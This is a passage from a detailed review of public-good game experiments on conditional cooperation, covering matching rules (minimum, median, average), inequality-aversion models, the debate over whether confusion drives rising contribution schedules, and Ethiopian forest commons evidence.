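Here π_1 is her monetary payoff, α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β measures how much she dislikes being ahead. The model assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least β, and that β is between 0 and 1. In a public-good game everyone receives the same return from the public good, so a player who contributes 2 tokens less than another ends up 2 tokens ahead.

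Suppose λ is 0.5, which means that each token player 1 contributes costs her 0.5 on balance. It also lowers her position by one unit relative to each of the other two. The effect on her utility depends on how much she is already contributing:

| Player 1's contribution | Effect of one more token on her utility |
|---|---|
| **Below both others** | β − 0.5 |
| **Between the two** | −0.5 − α/2 + β/2 |
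| **Above both others** | −0.5 − α |

While she earns more than both other players, contributing another token reduces both inequalities, and she gains from it if β is above 0.5. Once she contributes more than the lower contributor, each further token puts her further behind that player and reduces her lead over the other. Because α is at least β, the loss from falling further behind is at least as large as the gain from reducing her lead, and she also loses money. She therefore matches the minimum if β is above 0.5 and gives nothing if it is below.

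Suppose the others contribute 2 and 4 tokens, α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Each of her first two tokens raises her utility by 0.1, and a third would lower it by 0.6, so she contributes 2.

In the usual four-player game with λ = 0.4, she contributes only if β is above 0.6, and even then no more than the minimum. But with four players and λ = 0.75, a token costs her only 0.25. If α and β are both 0.9, she gains 0.05 from each token she contributes between the minimum and the median, so she matches the median.

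*Heterogeneity and Cooperation* (Kölle, 2012) compares Fehr and Schmidt's model with two others. The three differ in how they predict a person's contribution will change if the others' contributions become more unequal but their average stays the same. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts a decrease. Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's model predicts no change, because it assumes that people compare their own payoff with the group's average payoff. In Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, the contribution may increase, because people care about total earnings and about whoever earns least. The highest contributor in a public-good game earns least, and someone who wants to help her may give as much as she does.

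### Complete schedules in groups of three

In an experiment at an Australian university in 2010, 123 participants played in groups of three with λ = 0.5. Each had 6 points and could contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6 of them. Ignoring order, the other two players' contributions could form only ten combinations, so each participant could state a contribution for every one. As in the 2001 experiment, a random draw decided whose schedule took effect.

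The analysis classified people using only the four cases in which the other two players contributed the same amount. Someone counted as a conditional cooperator if her contribution never fell as the others' rose, and was higher when they gave 6 each than when they gave nothing. There were 41 conditional cooperators (33%) and 61 free riders (50%). This is more free riding than in most experiments of this kind.

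Three pairs of cases have the same average but a different spread. The conditional cooperators gave less in the more unequal case each time:

| Others' average | Equal or nearly equal | More unequal |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.61 (others gave 2 and 2) | 1.02 (others gave 0 and 4) |
| **3** | 2.20 (others gave 2 and 4) | 1.41 (others gave 0 and 6) |
| **4** | 3.02 (others gave 4 and 4) | 2.49 (others gave 2 and 6) |

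All three differences are statistically significant, so the conditional cooperators do not respond to the average alone. They do not simply match the minimum either, because then they would give nothing whenever one of the others gave nothing. Instead, they gave 1.02 in that case if the other player contributed 4, and 1.41 if she contributed 6.

A regression on all ten cases separates the effects of the two contributions. With the other contribution held fixed, conditional cooperators gave 0.55 points more when the lower contribution rose by one point and 0.28 points more when the higher one did. Someone who matched the average would give 0.5 more for either increase. Someone who matched the minimum would give 1 more when the lower contribution rose and nothing more when the higher one did. The lower contribution therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the total response, compared with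 half under average-matching and all of it under minimum-matching.

These are averages over 41 people, so they do not show that any one person followed such a compromise. A group in which one-third followed the minimum and two-thirds followed the average would respond in the same proportions. The result also depends on who is included. Among all 62 people who contributed something in at least one case, the effects were 0.31 for the lower contribution and 0.26 for the higher, which was not a significant difference.

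The experiment also splits the selfish bias into two parts. Conditional cooperators gave 0.39 less than the average when the others contributed 2 each, and 0.98 less when the others contributed 0 and 4. People thus keep something for themselves even when it is clear what matching would require, and keep more when the others' contributions are unequal. The shortfall under equal contributions is a problem for Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which a person either matches equal contributions fully or gives nothing.

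With only two other players, the median of their contributions equals the average, so finding out which of the two a person follows requires a larger group.

### Unequal contributions in groups of four

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, asked 120 participants in China how much they would contribute in three cases. In each case, the other three group members contributed 10 tokens on average. Everyone had 20 tokens, λ was 0.5, and participants played the game once.

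| Others' contributions | Minimum | Median | All participants gave | Those who ever gave anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10, 10, 10** | 10 | 10 | 5.23 | 9.09 |
| **5, 8, 17** | 5 | 8 | 4.21 | 7.32 |
| **0, 11, 19** | 0 | 11 | 3.35 | 5.83 |

People gave the least in the last case, where they would have given the most if they had followed the median. Those who ever contributed still gave 5.83 tokens in that case, whereas matching the minimum would have meant giving nothing. They reduced their contributions by about a third of a token for each token by which the minimum fell.

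These results also count against Sugden's principle in its full form. With λ = 0.5, any three members gain from contributing together, so under the principle a participant owes at least the median. The median is higher in the last case than in the second, so her contribution should have been higher too.

Participants saw the three cases together in a short table, which is a weakness of the design. The spread was the most obvious difference between the cases, and people who would not have noticed it otherwise may have felt they ought to react to it. This objection applies less to the 2015 experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, because its ten cases differed in both average and spread. Participants in that experiment also gave less on average when the spread was wider.

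Wang and colleagues also asked participants how socially appropriate various contributions were, and paid them if their answer matched the most common one. In all three cases, participants rated contributing 10 as the most appropriate choice, though less strongly when the others' contributions were more unequal. They also expected other participants to contribute less as the spread grew, from 7.2 to 5.9 to 4.2 tokens. Many people seem to regard the average as the right amount to give but feel less bound by it when some of the others ignore it. However, the changes in these ratings did not significantly explain the changes in contributions.

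### Seeing the average or seeing each person

People who see only the average contribution can't tell whether someone gave very little, and this may lead them to give less themselves. Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2015) tested this in *Conditioning on what?* by varying what people learned about the others in a one-shot game.

An earlier version of the study, in Kölle's thesis, describes the design. In Cologne, 248 participants played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4. Sixty-four of them filled in the usual table of averages. The other 184 saw the three other members' contributions separately, and 64 of those 184 also saw the average.

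There are 1,771 possible combinations of three contributions when order is ignored, so the researchers selected 35 and added each participant's real case, which showed what the other members of her group had actually contributed. Participants knew that only one of the 36 cases was real but not which, so they had a reason to treat every case as if it would determine their pay. Afterwards, only six of the 184 participants correctly guessed which case was real, about as many as chance would produce.

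Hartig and colleagues found that people generally contributed more when they saw individual contributions than when they saw only the average. The difference was largest when the others had given similar amounts, and smaller when participants saw both kinds of information. This fits the idea that people who see only an average suspect that someone gave little. Kölle adds that people may also find the uncertainty convenient, because they can believe that someone else is giving little and use this as an excuse to do the same.

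People who saw individual contributions gave less on average when those contributions varied more. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts an effect in this direction, but it does not account for the majority who responded mainly to the average. Low contributors influenced people more than high contributors did, which helps explain why a wider spread reduced contributions.

The two versions of the study differ in emphasis. Kölle attributes the effect of the spread mainly to a considerable fraction of people who follow the minimum, while the abstract of the later version stresses that the majority follow the average. Both can be true, because a minority who follow the minimum will lower the group's mean response to unequal contributions even if everyone else ignores the inequality.

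### The summaries people use and the ones they pay for

*How Unconditional is Conditional Cooperation?*, an undated working paper, describes an experiment in Prague that compared the minimum, median, maximum and average for the same people. It reports results for 88 participants in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a return of λ = 0.75. The researchers chose this return, which is higher than in most of this literature, after contributions in a pilot session with λ = 0.4 disappointed them.

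Participants first responded to 23 cases in which they saw the contributions of all three other players. They then filled in four tables, each showing only one summary of those contributions. The share of conditional cooperators was similar in all four tables: 44% for the minimum, 49% for the median, 44% for the maximum and 42% for the average. But only 29 participants (33%) were conditional cooperators in every table.

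To find out which summary each person used, the researchers compared her responses to the full cases with her entries in the tables. If the others had contributed 0, 1 and 10, they compared her response with what she had entered for a minimum of 0, a median of 1, a maximum of 10 and an average of 4. They did this for all 23 cases and picked the table with the smallest average squared difference. For the 29 consistent conditional cooperators, the best predictors were:

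| Summary | Number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 15 | 52% |
| **Median** | 8 | 28% |
| **Minimum** | 4 | 14% |
| **Maximum** | 2 | 7% |

This method does not require an exact match, so a person who always gives half the average still counts as following it. The answer can also depend on which rules the researchers compare, because the median came out ahead when they left out the average.

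The result is hard to reconcile with Sugden's principle. When λ is 0.75, any two people gain from contributing together, so the principle requires a person to contribute as much as the highest contributor. Only two of the 29 came closest to following the maximum.

The paper's explanation of the selfish bias is less convincing. In the table that showed only the minimum, conditional cooperators gave, on average, almost exactly the amount shown. The researchers conclude that the bias is "a mere artifact" of showing people the average. But if the lowest contribution is 4, the average is probably higher, so someone who contributes 4 may still be giving less than she expects the others to give on average. The shortfall that remains when the others contribute equal amounts, as in the Australian experiment, is better evidence about the bias, because the average, median and minimum are then the same.

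Participants could also pay one or two tokens to make one of the four tables more likely to determine their earnings. Of the 37 who did, 24 chose the minimum, 11 the average, two the median and none the maximum. The average nevertheless best predicted the behaviour of most conditional cooperators.

Participants could not expect to save money by paying the fee. A contributed token cost them only 0.25 after the return, so the expected saving from having a less demanding table count was always smaller than the fee. Some may have paid to avoid giving more than the lowest contributor. Others probably misunderstood the choice, since seven of the 24 consistent free riders also paid, although they contributed nothing whichever table counted. These payments are weaker evidence about people's rules than their contributions are.

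### Matching in repeated games

Croson's evidence for the median comes from a different setting. She ran four experiments at the University of Arizona, each with 24 students in groups of four. Each student played two games of ten rounds, with 25 tokens per round and a λ of 0.5. Students chose a contribution in each round instead of filling in schedules, a method called direct response.

In the first experiment, students guessed the total contribution of the other three before choosing their own. They contributed 0.20 tokens more for each extra token in the guessed total, or about 0.61 more for each extra token in the expected average. Of the 24 students, 22 tended to contribute more when they expected the others to contribute more. Reciprocity predicts this pattern, but altruism and Kantian commitment do not.

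In the next two experiments, Croson did not ask for guesses and compared each student's contribution with what the others actually gave in the same round. The relationship was weaker but still positive. Students gave 0.08 tokens more for each extra token in the others' total when groups stayed together, and 0.06 more when the groups changed after every round. Concern for one's reputation should have little effect on the second figure, because the groups kept changing.

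The fourth experiment kept groups together and showed students each member's contribution after every round. Croson then estimated how well the minimum, median and maximum of the others' contributions predicted a student's own:

| Others' contributions | Effect estimated separately | Effect estimated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum** | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| **Median** | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| **Maximum** | 0.13 | 0.04 |

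Each number is the change in a student's contribution for one extra token. Only the median has a statistically significant effect in the joint estimate, which holds the other two measures constant. Croson concludes that people try to match the median or the average, not the minimum, which is what she takes Sugden to suggest. However, with λ = 0.5 any three members gain from contributing together, so Sugden's full principle also requires people to contribute at least the median in this game. Her result therefore counts against simple minimum-matching but not against his theory. The one-shot results from China and Prague are stronger evidence against the theory.

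Croson's experiment does not show that people follow the median rather than the average. The median predicted contributions better than the minimum and the maximum, but so did the average when she used it instead. When she included both, neither had a significant effect because they were so highly correlated (0.92). She kept the median mainly because, like the minimum and maximum, it is one particular person's contribution.

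In these data, unlike in schedules, a student chose her contribution without knowing what the others gave in that round, so she could only match what she expected from earlier rounds. The lowest and highest contributions may be harder to predict than the middle one, in which case their estimated effects would be small even if students cared about them. In groups that stayed together, a student could also contribute to encourage the others, and all four members were reacting to the same history, so their contributions could move together for reasons other than matching.

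The one-shot schedules avoid these problems because participants state a response to known contributions. They should therefore be better evidence of which rule people would choose in a single play. Croson's results are more relevant to how contributions develop when the same people meet again.

### How the rule changes with the game and the information

In the weakest-link game, Croson, Enrique Fatás and Tibor Neugebauer found that participants match the minimum instead. This is the most profitable reply, and even a generous person has no reason to invest more. The payoffs alone can therefore explain why people don't follow the middle of the group here as they do in the public-good game. They need not hold different principles in the two games.

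Within a single game, the way others' contributions are summarised also affects how much people give. In the Prague experiment, when the others had given 0, 1 and 10 tokens, participants who saw only the maximum gave 2.1 tokens more, on average, than under any of the other three summaries. When the others had given 0, 9 and 10, those who saw only the minimum gave 3.3 tokens less than under the most favourable summary. These differences are large for people with only 10 tokens, and they arise mainly because participants respond to whatever number they see.

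Showing only the average did not produce the highest contributions in any of the 22 cases that all participants faced. In 19 of these cases, participants gave more when they saw all three contributions than when they saw only the average, and the mean difference over all 22 was 0.44 tokens. This agrees with what Hartig and colleagues found. However, everyone in Prague saw the full cases before filling in the tables, so a general decline in generosity during the session could have contributed to the difference. Hartig and colleagues gave the different kinds of information to different people, which rules out this explanation for their result.

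No single kind of information raises contributions in every group. Showing each person's contribution encourages giving when everyone gives about the same amount, but it also exposes anyone who gives very little. Showing only the highest contribution can raise giving in a very unequal group, but it works by hiding what the others gave, and people who later learned that the rest had given nothing might give less.

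## Whether the schedules show willingness to cooperate or misunderstanding

A rising contribution schedule shows willingness to cooperate only if the person who wrote it knew that contributing would cost her money. Many participants in the standard experiment seem not to know this, or to ignore it. They write rising schedules even when their partners are computers, and some respond to numbers that have nothing to do with the game. But misunderstanding does not explain all the evidence. Most people who closely match others' contributions stop when matching would leave everyone worse off, and in Ethiopia, groups with more conditional cooperators manage their forests better.

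### Matching without wanting to cooperate

Someone who overlooks the cost of contributing in the public-good game may think she would earn the most by matching what the others give, as she would in the weakest-link game. If the others give 8, she enters 8, and so does someone who knowingly gives up money to be fair.

A person who is unsure what to enter may also start from the number next to the box, which psychologists call anchoring. The table encourages this because participants must respond to each of 21 different numbers. She may instead imitate the others because she thinks they know what they are doing or wants to behave as people normally do. Imitation could sustain cooperation in real groups, but it doesn't require her to care about anyone's payoff.

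The wording may add to the confusion, because "investing" tokens sounds like a risky venture that succeeds if others join in. Ferraro and Vossler (2010) found that people who played with computers gave less when the instructions referred to donations instead of investments.

### Schedules for playing with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by having people play with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so someone who contributes to benefit others has no reason to give it anything.

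In Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West's *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), 72 participants filled in the standard contribution table for a group whose other members were computers, so nobody else could benefit. About half were conditional cooperators, similar to the share in experiments with people. Participants who gave more to computers also tended to give more when they played with people.

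The researchers asked participants whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a round depends on what the others contribute, which it does not. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income contributed more, and conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand. The usual pre-game control questions did not guarantee understanding.

The 2016 experiment was small, and its participants filled in a table only for computers, so the researchers had to compare these schedules with other people's from earlier studies. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) removes both limitations. In Lausanne, 845 people filled in the table once for a group of people and once for a group of computers, with 20 tokens and λ = 0.4.

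| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperators** | 76% | 69% |
| **Free riders** | 10% | 17% |
| **Exact matchers** | 10% | 8% |
| **Average contribution over all rows** | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Only 61 people, or 7%, cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. The 7% is a strict measure of genuine cooperation, because someone who matched people exactly but entered a single token for computers in the top row would count as a conditional cooperator with both. But on average, people gave computers 89% as much as they gave other people, and that figure does not depend on the classification.

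For 64 participants, the researchers pre-filled every row with a zero, so free riding took no effort. When they played with computers, 58% of these participants still replaced the zeros with a rising schedule, so laziness does not explain the result either.

People may treat computers as human. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that participants in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a person, but less often with a roulette wheel. Those participants knew nothing about how the computer would choose. In Lausanne, participants read that each computer would pick its contribution at random, and they had to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with computers. This made the computers more like roulette wheels, so the objection is weaker there.

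Participants might also match out of habit, because matching usually works well in everyday life. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* answers that if habit leads people to match computers by mistake, it could equally lead them to match strangers in a laboratory by mistake. This is a fair objection to treating schedules as considered choices, but a habit of matching would still lead people to cooperate outside the laboratory, whereas misreading the instructions would not. Experiments with computers cannot distinguish habit from misreading.

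### Separating the motives

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, kept human partners and varied the source of the number in the table. In Prague, 191 students played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and λ = 0.75. Each student filled in four tables, in varying order. The slope in the last column is the average increase in a student's contribution for each extra token in the number shown.

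| How the others' contributions arose | Number shown in the table | Conditional cooperators | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The others chose them** | Their average | 57.6% | 0.495 |
| **Three people outside the group chose them** | Their average | 56.0% | 0.492 |
| **A computer drew them at random** | Their average | 52.9% | 0.440 |
| **A computer drew them at random** | The average of three unrelated random numbers | 40.8% | 0.322 |

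The first table is the standard one. In the second, the other members did not choose their own contributions, which removes reciprocity because a participant could not reward them for being kind. In the third, nobody chose the contributions, which also removes conformity, the wish to behave as others do. But a participant who disliked unequal payoffs still had a reason to respond, because she could tell from the number how much the others were really contributing. In the fourth table, she could learn nothing about the game from the number. A slope there can come only from what Katuščák and Miklánek call residual factors, mainly confusion and anchoring.

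Subtracting one slope from another gives the contribution of each motive. Residual factors account for 65% of the slope in the standard table, inequality aversion for 24%, conformity for about 10% and reciprocity for less than 1%.

The subtraction works only if the effects of the motives add up, so that each has the same strength whether or not the others are present, and this may not be true. A person might, for example, dislike inequality enough to respond with a slope of 0.5 whenever she knows the others' real contributions. When she has no better basis for her choice, she anchors on the number shown and responds with a slope of 0.3. The method would attribute 60% of her conditional cooperation to residual factors, although anchoring played no part in her answers to the standard table.

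The method could also underestimate confusion. A person who mistakes the public-good game for a weakest-link game thinks she should match what the others actually contribute. So she responds to the number in the first three tables, but has no reason to do so in the fourth. The subtraction would count her mistake as aversion to inequality.

Participants who saw four similar tables in a row might have missed the differences between them. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore gave the first table to 60 new people and the fourth to another 60. They stated outright in the new instructions that the number in the fourth table had no connection with the others' contributions, and they quizzed participants on the rules. The slope was 0.475 for the first table and 0.282 for the fourth, so residual factors accounted for 59% of conditional cooperation. Among people who answered every quiz question about the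 table correctly, the slopes were 0.542 and 0.243, and the share was 45%. The researchers conclude that residual factors account for at least 40% of conditional cooperation.

Participants may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted a rising schedule. Katuščák and Miklánek use estimates of such effects from other experiments to calculate that this could explain at most 22% of the response to the irrelevant numbers.

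The near absence of reciprocity is less surprising given that the other three members gain when they all contribute more. With λ = 0.75, if each of them contributes one more token, each gives up 1 and gets back 2.25, so a participant may not feel that she owes them anything in return. With the usual λ of 0.4, each would get back 1.2 and still gain.

### Explaining the game more clearly

If confusion produces rising schedules, a better explanation of the game should make them rarer. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* with 93 students in Munich, in groups of three with λ = 0.5. About half read only the standard instructions. The rest also read a paragraph explaining that contributing nothing maximises a person's own income whatever the others do, and that full contributions by everyone maximise the group's income.

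Of those who read the extra paragraph, 66.7% were conditional cooperators and 17.8% were free riders, compared with 60.4% and 12.5% of the others. Neither the distribution of types nor the slope of the schedules differed significantly between the two groups, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The extra paragraph did not significantly improve participants' answers to 16 control questions, so it may have barely changed their understanding. The sample was also too small to detect moderate effects. For unconditional contributions, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of at least 3.8 tokens from an average of 9.2. Still, two-thirds of the people who had read that contributing zero would earn them the most wrote rising schedules.

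Longer instructions don't always improve understanding. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports an online experiment that tested whether people knew both what was best for themselves and what was best for the group. The share who knew both was 43% after short instructions, 32% after longer instructions with numerical examples, and 51% after an interactive demonstration.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, did not let participants start until they had answered every control question correctly. They then asked how much a person should contribute to maximise her own benefit if the others had contributed 30 in total. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other failed to give the correct answer, zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences explain contributions to groups of people, and suggest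 that social norms may be the main reason people contribute to groups of computers.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, note that 74% of participants in the second experiment wrongly answered the question from 2016, which asks whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. They suggest that some people think their own choice can influence the others' choices in the same round. They also cite a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in which about 40% wrongly answered a question similar to Wang and colleagues', although they had passed a quiz. The schedules of these confused participants differed substantially from those of the others.

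The question about a given total is more relevant to contribution schedules, because participants also respond to a given amount in each row of the table. A person who answers it correctly should know that contributing zero earns her the most in every row. But participants answered it after unusually thorough training, so we can infer little from the low error rates about people in ordinary experiments.

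Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues did not compare their training with ordinary instructions. They also note that participants still contributed substantially to computers. This suggests that people can know how to maximise their earnings and still cooperate with a machine, so neither misunderstood payoffs nor concern for other people can be the only explanation. In *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation.

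Fosgaard and Wengström add that some people misunderstand what is best for the group rather than what is best for themselves. Someone who doesn't realise that the group gains from contributions may give nothing even though she wants to help. Confusion can therefore make people look less willing to cooperate than they are, as well as more. This would fit the results from Prague, where people with perfect quiz scores had a steeper average schedule in the standard table than the full sample.

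The conclusion depends heavily on how researchers measure understanding. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but people who misunderstand a game often don't know it. The Hungarian online survey in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) used two test questions and found no significant difference between the answers of those who passed and those who failed. The survey was unpaid, so respondents could not lose money by making a mistake. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (2026) cites work from both sides of the dispute and tries to infer people's intentions from their choices in repeated play, but any such inference depends on how well the players understood their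 payoffs.

### Games in which matching can be a mistake

Fallucchi and colleagues tested participants' understanding without asking them about it. The 148 British participants filled in schedules for the standard game and for three new games in which copying a low average would hurt everyone. A contributed token always paid each of the four group members 40p, but in the new games the value of keeping a token varied.

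In the simplest new game, the first token a person kept was worth £1.15 to her, and each further one was worth 6p less than the one before. Each token she contributed paid 40p to every member of the group, including her. The thirteenth token she kept was worth 43p and the fourteenth 37p, so she earned the most by keeping 13 of her 20 tokens and contributing 7, whatever the others did. If the others contributed 3 on average and she matched them, she would keep four more tokens, worth £1.12 in total. Contributing those four tokens would pay £1.60 to her and to each of the others.

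In that row, someone who copies the number shown enters 3, while someone who understands the game and wants to do her share enters 7 and matches the others' average only when it exceeds 7. The typical schedule of people who had closely matched the average in the standard game followed the second pattern.

In another of the games, the most profitable contribution fell from 9 to 4 as the others' average rose from 0 to 20. The typical close matcher began at about 9, fell to 7 when the others gave 7, and then rose with their average. Someone who simply copied numbers would not produce this V-shaped schedule. Only four of the 148 participants, two of whom were close matchers, systematically made choices that hurt everyone in all three new games.

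This is the best evidence that many close matchers understand the game. It also counts against the idea that they mistake the game for a weakest-link game, since in the simplest new game they typically contributed 7 even when the others gave nothing. But close matchers were only 27% of the sample. Weak conditional cooperators, whose schedules in the standard game were closest to half the average, made up another 22%. In two of the three new games, their schedules did not differ significantly from those of people who maximised their own earnings.

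Unlike in ordinary experiments, the screen also showed what each token would earn if the participant kept or contributed it. In the standard game, the shares of close matchers and free riders did not differ significantly from those in earlier experiments, so the clearer display did not eliminate matching. But unconditional contributions were lower, with close matchers giving 6.1 tokens on average, compared with 10.2 in three earlier experiments. The display may have prevented some mistakes, or these participants may have expected less from one another.

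Fallucchi and colleagues explain close matching by a social norm. In their model, a person who gives less than the others' average loses utility equal to ρ times the square of the shortfall. In the standard game, withholding one token saves her 0.6, so she matches exactly if ρ is above 0.6. The model has no such penalty for giving more than the average, so she gives 7 when that earns her more. Aversion to inequality fits less well, because a person who disliked earning less than the others would hesitate to contribute 7 when they gave only 3.

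The model is less convincing for weak conditional cooperators, whose ρ Fallucchi and colleagues estimate to be between 0.015 and 0.03. At 0.03, a person in the standard game would give 10 tokens less than the others' average, and nothing when that average was 10 or below. But a person who contributes half the average would give 5 when the others give 10.

Katuščák and Miklánek found a larger role for aversion to inequality, but the two results may be compatible. A person who thinks she should put in as much as the others may respond to their actual contributions even if a computer chose the amounts. In the Prague experiment, this response would count as aversion to inequality.

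### Whether schedules predict contributions

A schedule is also more credible if it predicts what a person does when she plays without a table. Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) tested this for simultaneous play. If a person expects the others to contribute 8 on average, the prediction is her entry in the row for 8. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites their results as evidence that schedules predict people's behaviour well, given their beliefs.

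Other evidence is more mixed. Burlando and Guala, in *Conditional cooperation: New evidence from a public goods experiment*, found that schedules sorted people into types roughly correctly but underestimated how much conditional cooperators gave in an ordinary public-good game. In Munich, Granulo and colleagues had participants play ten rounds after filling in their schedules. In the first round, contributions rose by 0.93 tokens for each extra token a person expected from the others. With this expectation held constant, contributions rose by only 0.10 tokens for each extra token the person's schedule predicted, which was not significantly different from zero. Over all ten rounds, this second increase was 0.24 tokens, which was significant. However, participants stayed in the same groups, so they could also contribute to encourage others, a motive that a one-shot schedule does not capture.

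Even if the table perfectly predicted simultaneous play, that would show that it measures something lasting about how people play the game, but not whether they understand it. A person who mistakenly thinks that matching earns her the most will match both in the table and in simultaneous play.

### Changes in type over time and between games

Stable types don't prove willingness to cooperate either, since a misunderstanding can last as long as a preference. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) reviews the evidence on stability. In the five-month study by Volk and colleagues, 71% of the people who kept the same type throughout were conditional cooperators. Muller and colleagues had people fill in schedules for five successive games. Only 37% used the same type of strategy every time, but people who had cooperated conditionally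 in an earlier game did so again in the fifth 69% of the time.

Brosig and colleagues tested people three times within three months and found that conditional cooperation declined. Andreozzi and colleagues also found a decline. A decline would be expected if confused people gradually learned how to earn more, but it could also occur if people became less generous after others let them down. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used a repeated public-good game with 616 participants in Switzerland to separate what people learned about their own earnings from what they learned about others' contributions. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that learning how to earn more matters more than reacting to others.

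Types change more when the payoffs change. Gächter and colleagues used the same eight versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as Baader and colleagues and found that 13% of participants returned cooperation in every version, 13% never did, and the rest changed their strategy at least once.

This does not mean that people's preferences are unstable. Suppose both players get 500 if they cooperate, and a second mover who defects gets T while the first mover gets S. If β measures how much the second mover dislikes being ahead, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, she returns cooperation when

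β > (T − 500)/(T − S).

The right-hand side is about 0.20 when T = 600 and S = 90, and about 0.42 when T = 800 and S is the same. A person whose β is 0.3 therefore cooperates in the first game and defects in the second, although she cares equally about the other player in both. Participants' responses to the payoffs fit this model, and people who had not understood the payoffs would be unlikely to respond this way. But the game has only two players and two actions, and participants answered eight control questions before each version, so they probably understood it better than people usually understand a public-good game.

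In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew says it is more useful to ask when and where people cooperate than to sort them into cooperators and non-cooperators. The results on changing payoffs support this advice, even though they are evidence against his view that conditional cooperation mostly reflects confusion.

### Forest groups in Ethiopia

The strongest evidence that schedules measure something relevant outside the laboratory comes from forests that villagers manage together. Each user gains by taking more from the forest, but all lose if it deteriorates. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, measured conditional cooperation experimentally in 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia and compared it with the state of their forests. Groups with a larger share of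 conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully.

A survey suggested that this happened because conditional cooperators enforced cooperation by monitoring the forest, which takes time and effort. Besides matching the restraint of others, they made it harder for others to free-ride, which they cannot do when filling in a one-shot contribution schedule.

If rising schedules reflected only mistakes about the instructions, we would have little reason to expect more of them in groups with healthier forests. But the comparison does not show that conditional cooperation made the forests healthier. Living in a well-run group may teach people to expect cooperation and return it, or good leadership may improve both the forest and people's willingness to cooperate. It also does not rule out conformity, since people who imitate others in an experiment may also follow the local rules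 of forest use.

In later research on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi studied how formal rules and civic-mindedness work together. He found effects on young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not on conifers, which they avoid. The effects were largest for the species most vulnerable to browsing. This pattern is harder to explain by general differences between groups, because a group that merely had better soil or more rain would probably have more young conifers too. Rustagi attributes the effects to civic-minded people who enforce the rules, which deters free riding and makes others more optimistic about what everyone will contribute. He concludes that successful cooperation requires both the rules and people willing to uphold them.

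## What happens when schedules are played against one another

Researchers have worked out how much a group would invest if all its members followed their schedules at once, which the standard experiment does not measure. They did this by combining schedules that real people wrote and by letting invented rules compete. Exact matchers can stay at any level of investment, but people who return even a little less than others give can end up close to zero.

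### Straight-line schedules

Suppose every member of a group uses the same schedule:

a = α + β · (average of the others' contributions).

Here α is what a person contributes when the others contribute nothing, and the slope β is how much more she contributes for each extra token in their average. If everyone contributes the same amount a, then a = α + βa. When β is below 1, the only common fixed point is therefore

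a = α/(1 − β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.8, four players settle at 5 tokens each, wherever they start. If they begin at 20 and keep responding to one another's latest contributions, they move to 17, then 14.6, then 12.7, and the distance from 5 shrinks by a fifth each time. If they begin at 0, they climb to 1, 1.8 and 2.4 on the way to 5. With exact matching (α = 0 and β = 1), every common level is a fixed point, so players who start at the same contribution stay there.

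The outcome is very sensitive to the slope β when β is close to 1. With α = 1, a group settles at 5 if β is 0.8, at 10 if it is 0.9 and at 20 if it is 0.95. If an experiment estimated β at 0.9 ± 0.05, the group could settle anywhere from about 7 to 20.

Rounding makes the outcome depend partly on the starting point again. If the players with α = 1 and β = 0.8 round to the nearest token, every common level from 3 to 7 is a fixed point. A group that starts at 20 stops at 7, and one that starts at 0 stops at 3.

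Now replace one of the four players with a free rider. Each of the other three sees two contributions of x and one of 0, so without rounding

x = 1 + 0.8 · (2x/3), which gives x ≈ 2.1.

The group's total falls from 20 tokens to 6.4, although the free rider withholds only 5 of them. A group of exact matchers is even more fragile. If three people match the average exactly and the fourth contributes half of it, the only fixed point is zero, even though nobody is a free rider.

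If the schedules bind, the free rider in the first of these groups earns less than she would by using the same schedule as the others. With λ = 0.4 and 20 tokens each, she ends with 22.6 instead of 23. If she committed to contributing all 20, the others would raise their contributions to 13.6 each, and she would end with 24.3 and they with 30.7 each. Against three people with identical straight-line schedules, contributing more raises a player's own earnings only if the slope of those schedules is above 0.75. Below that, each token she adds raises the others' contributions too little for her to recover it.

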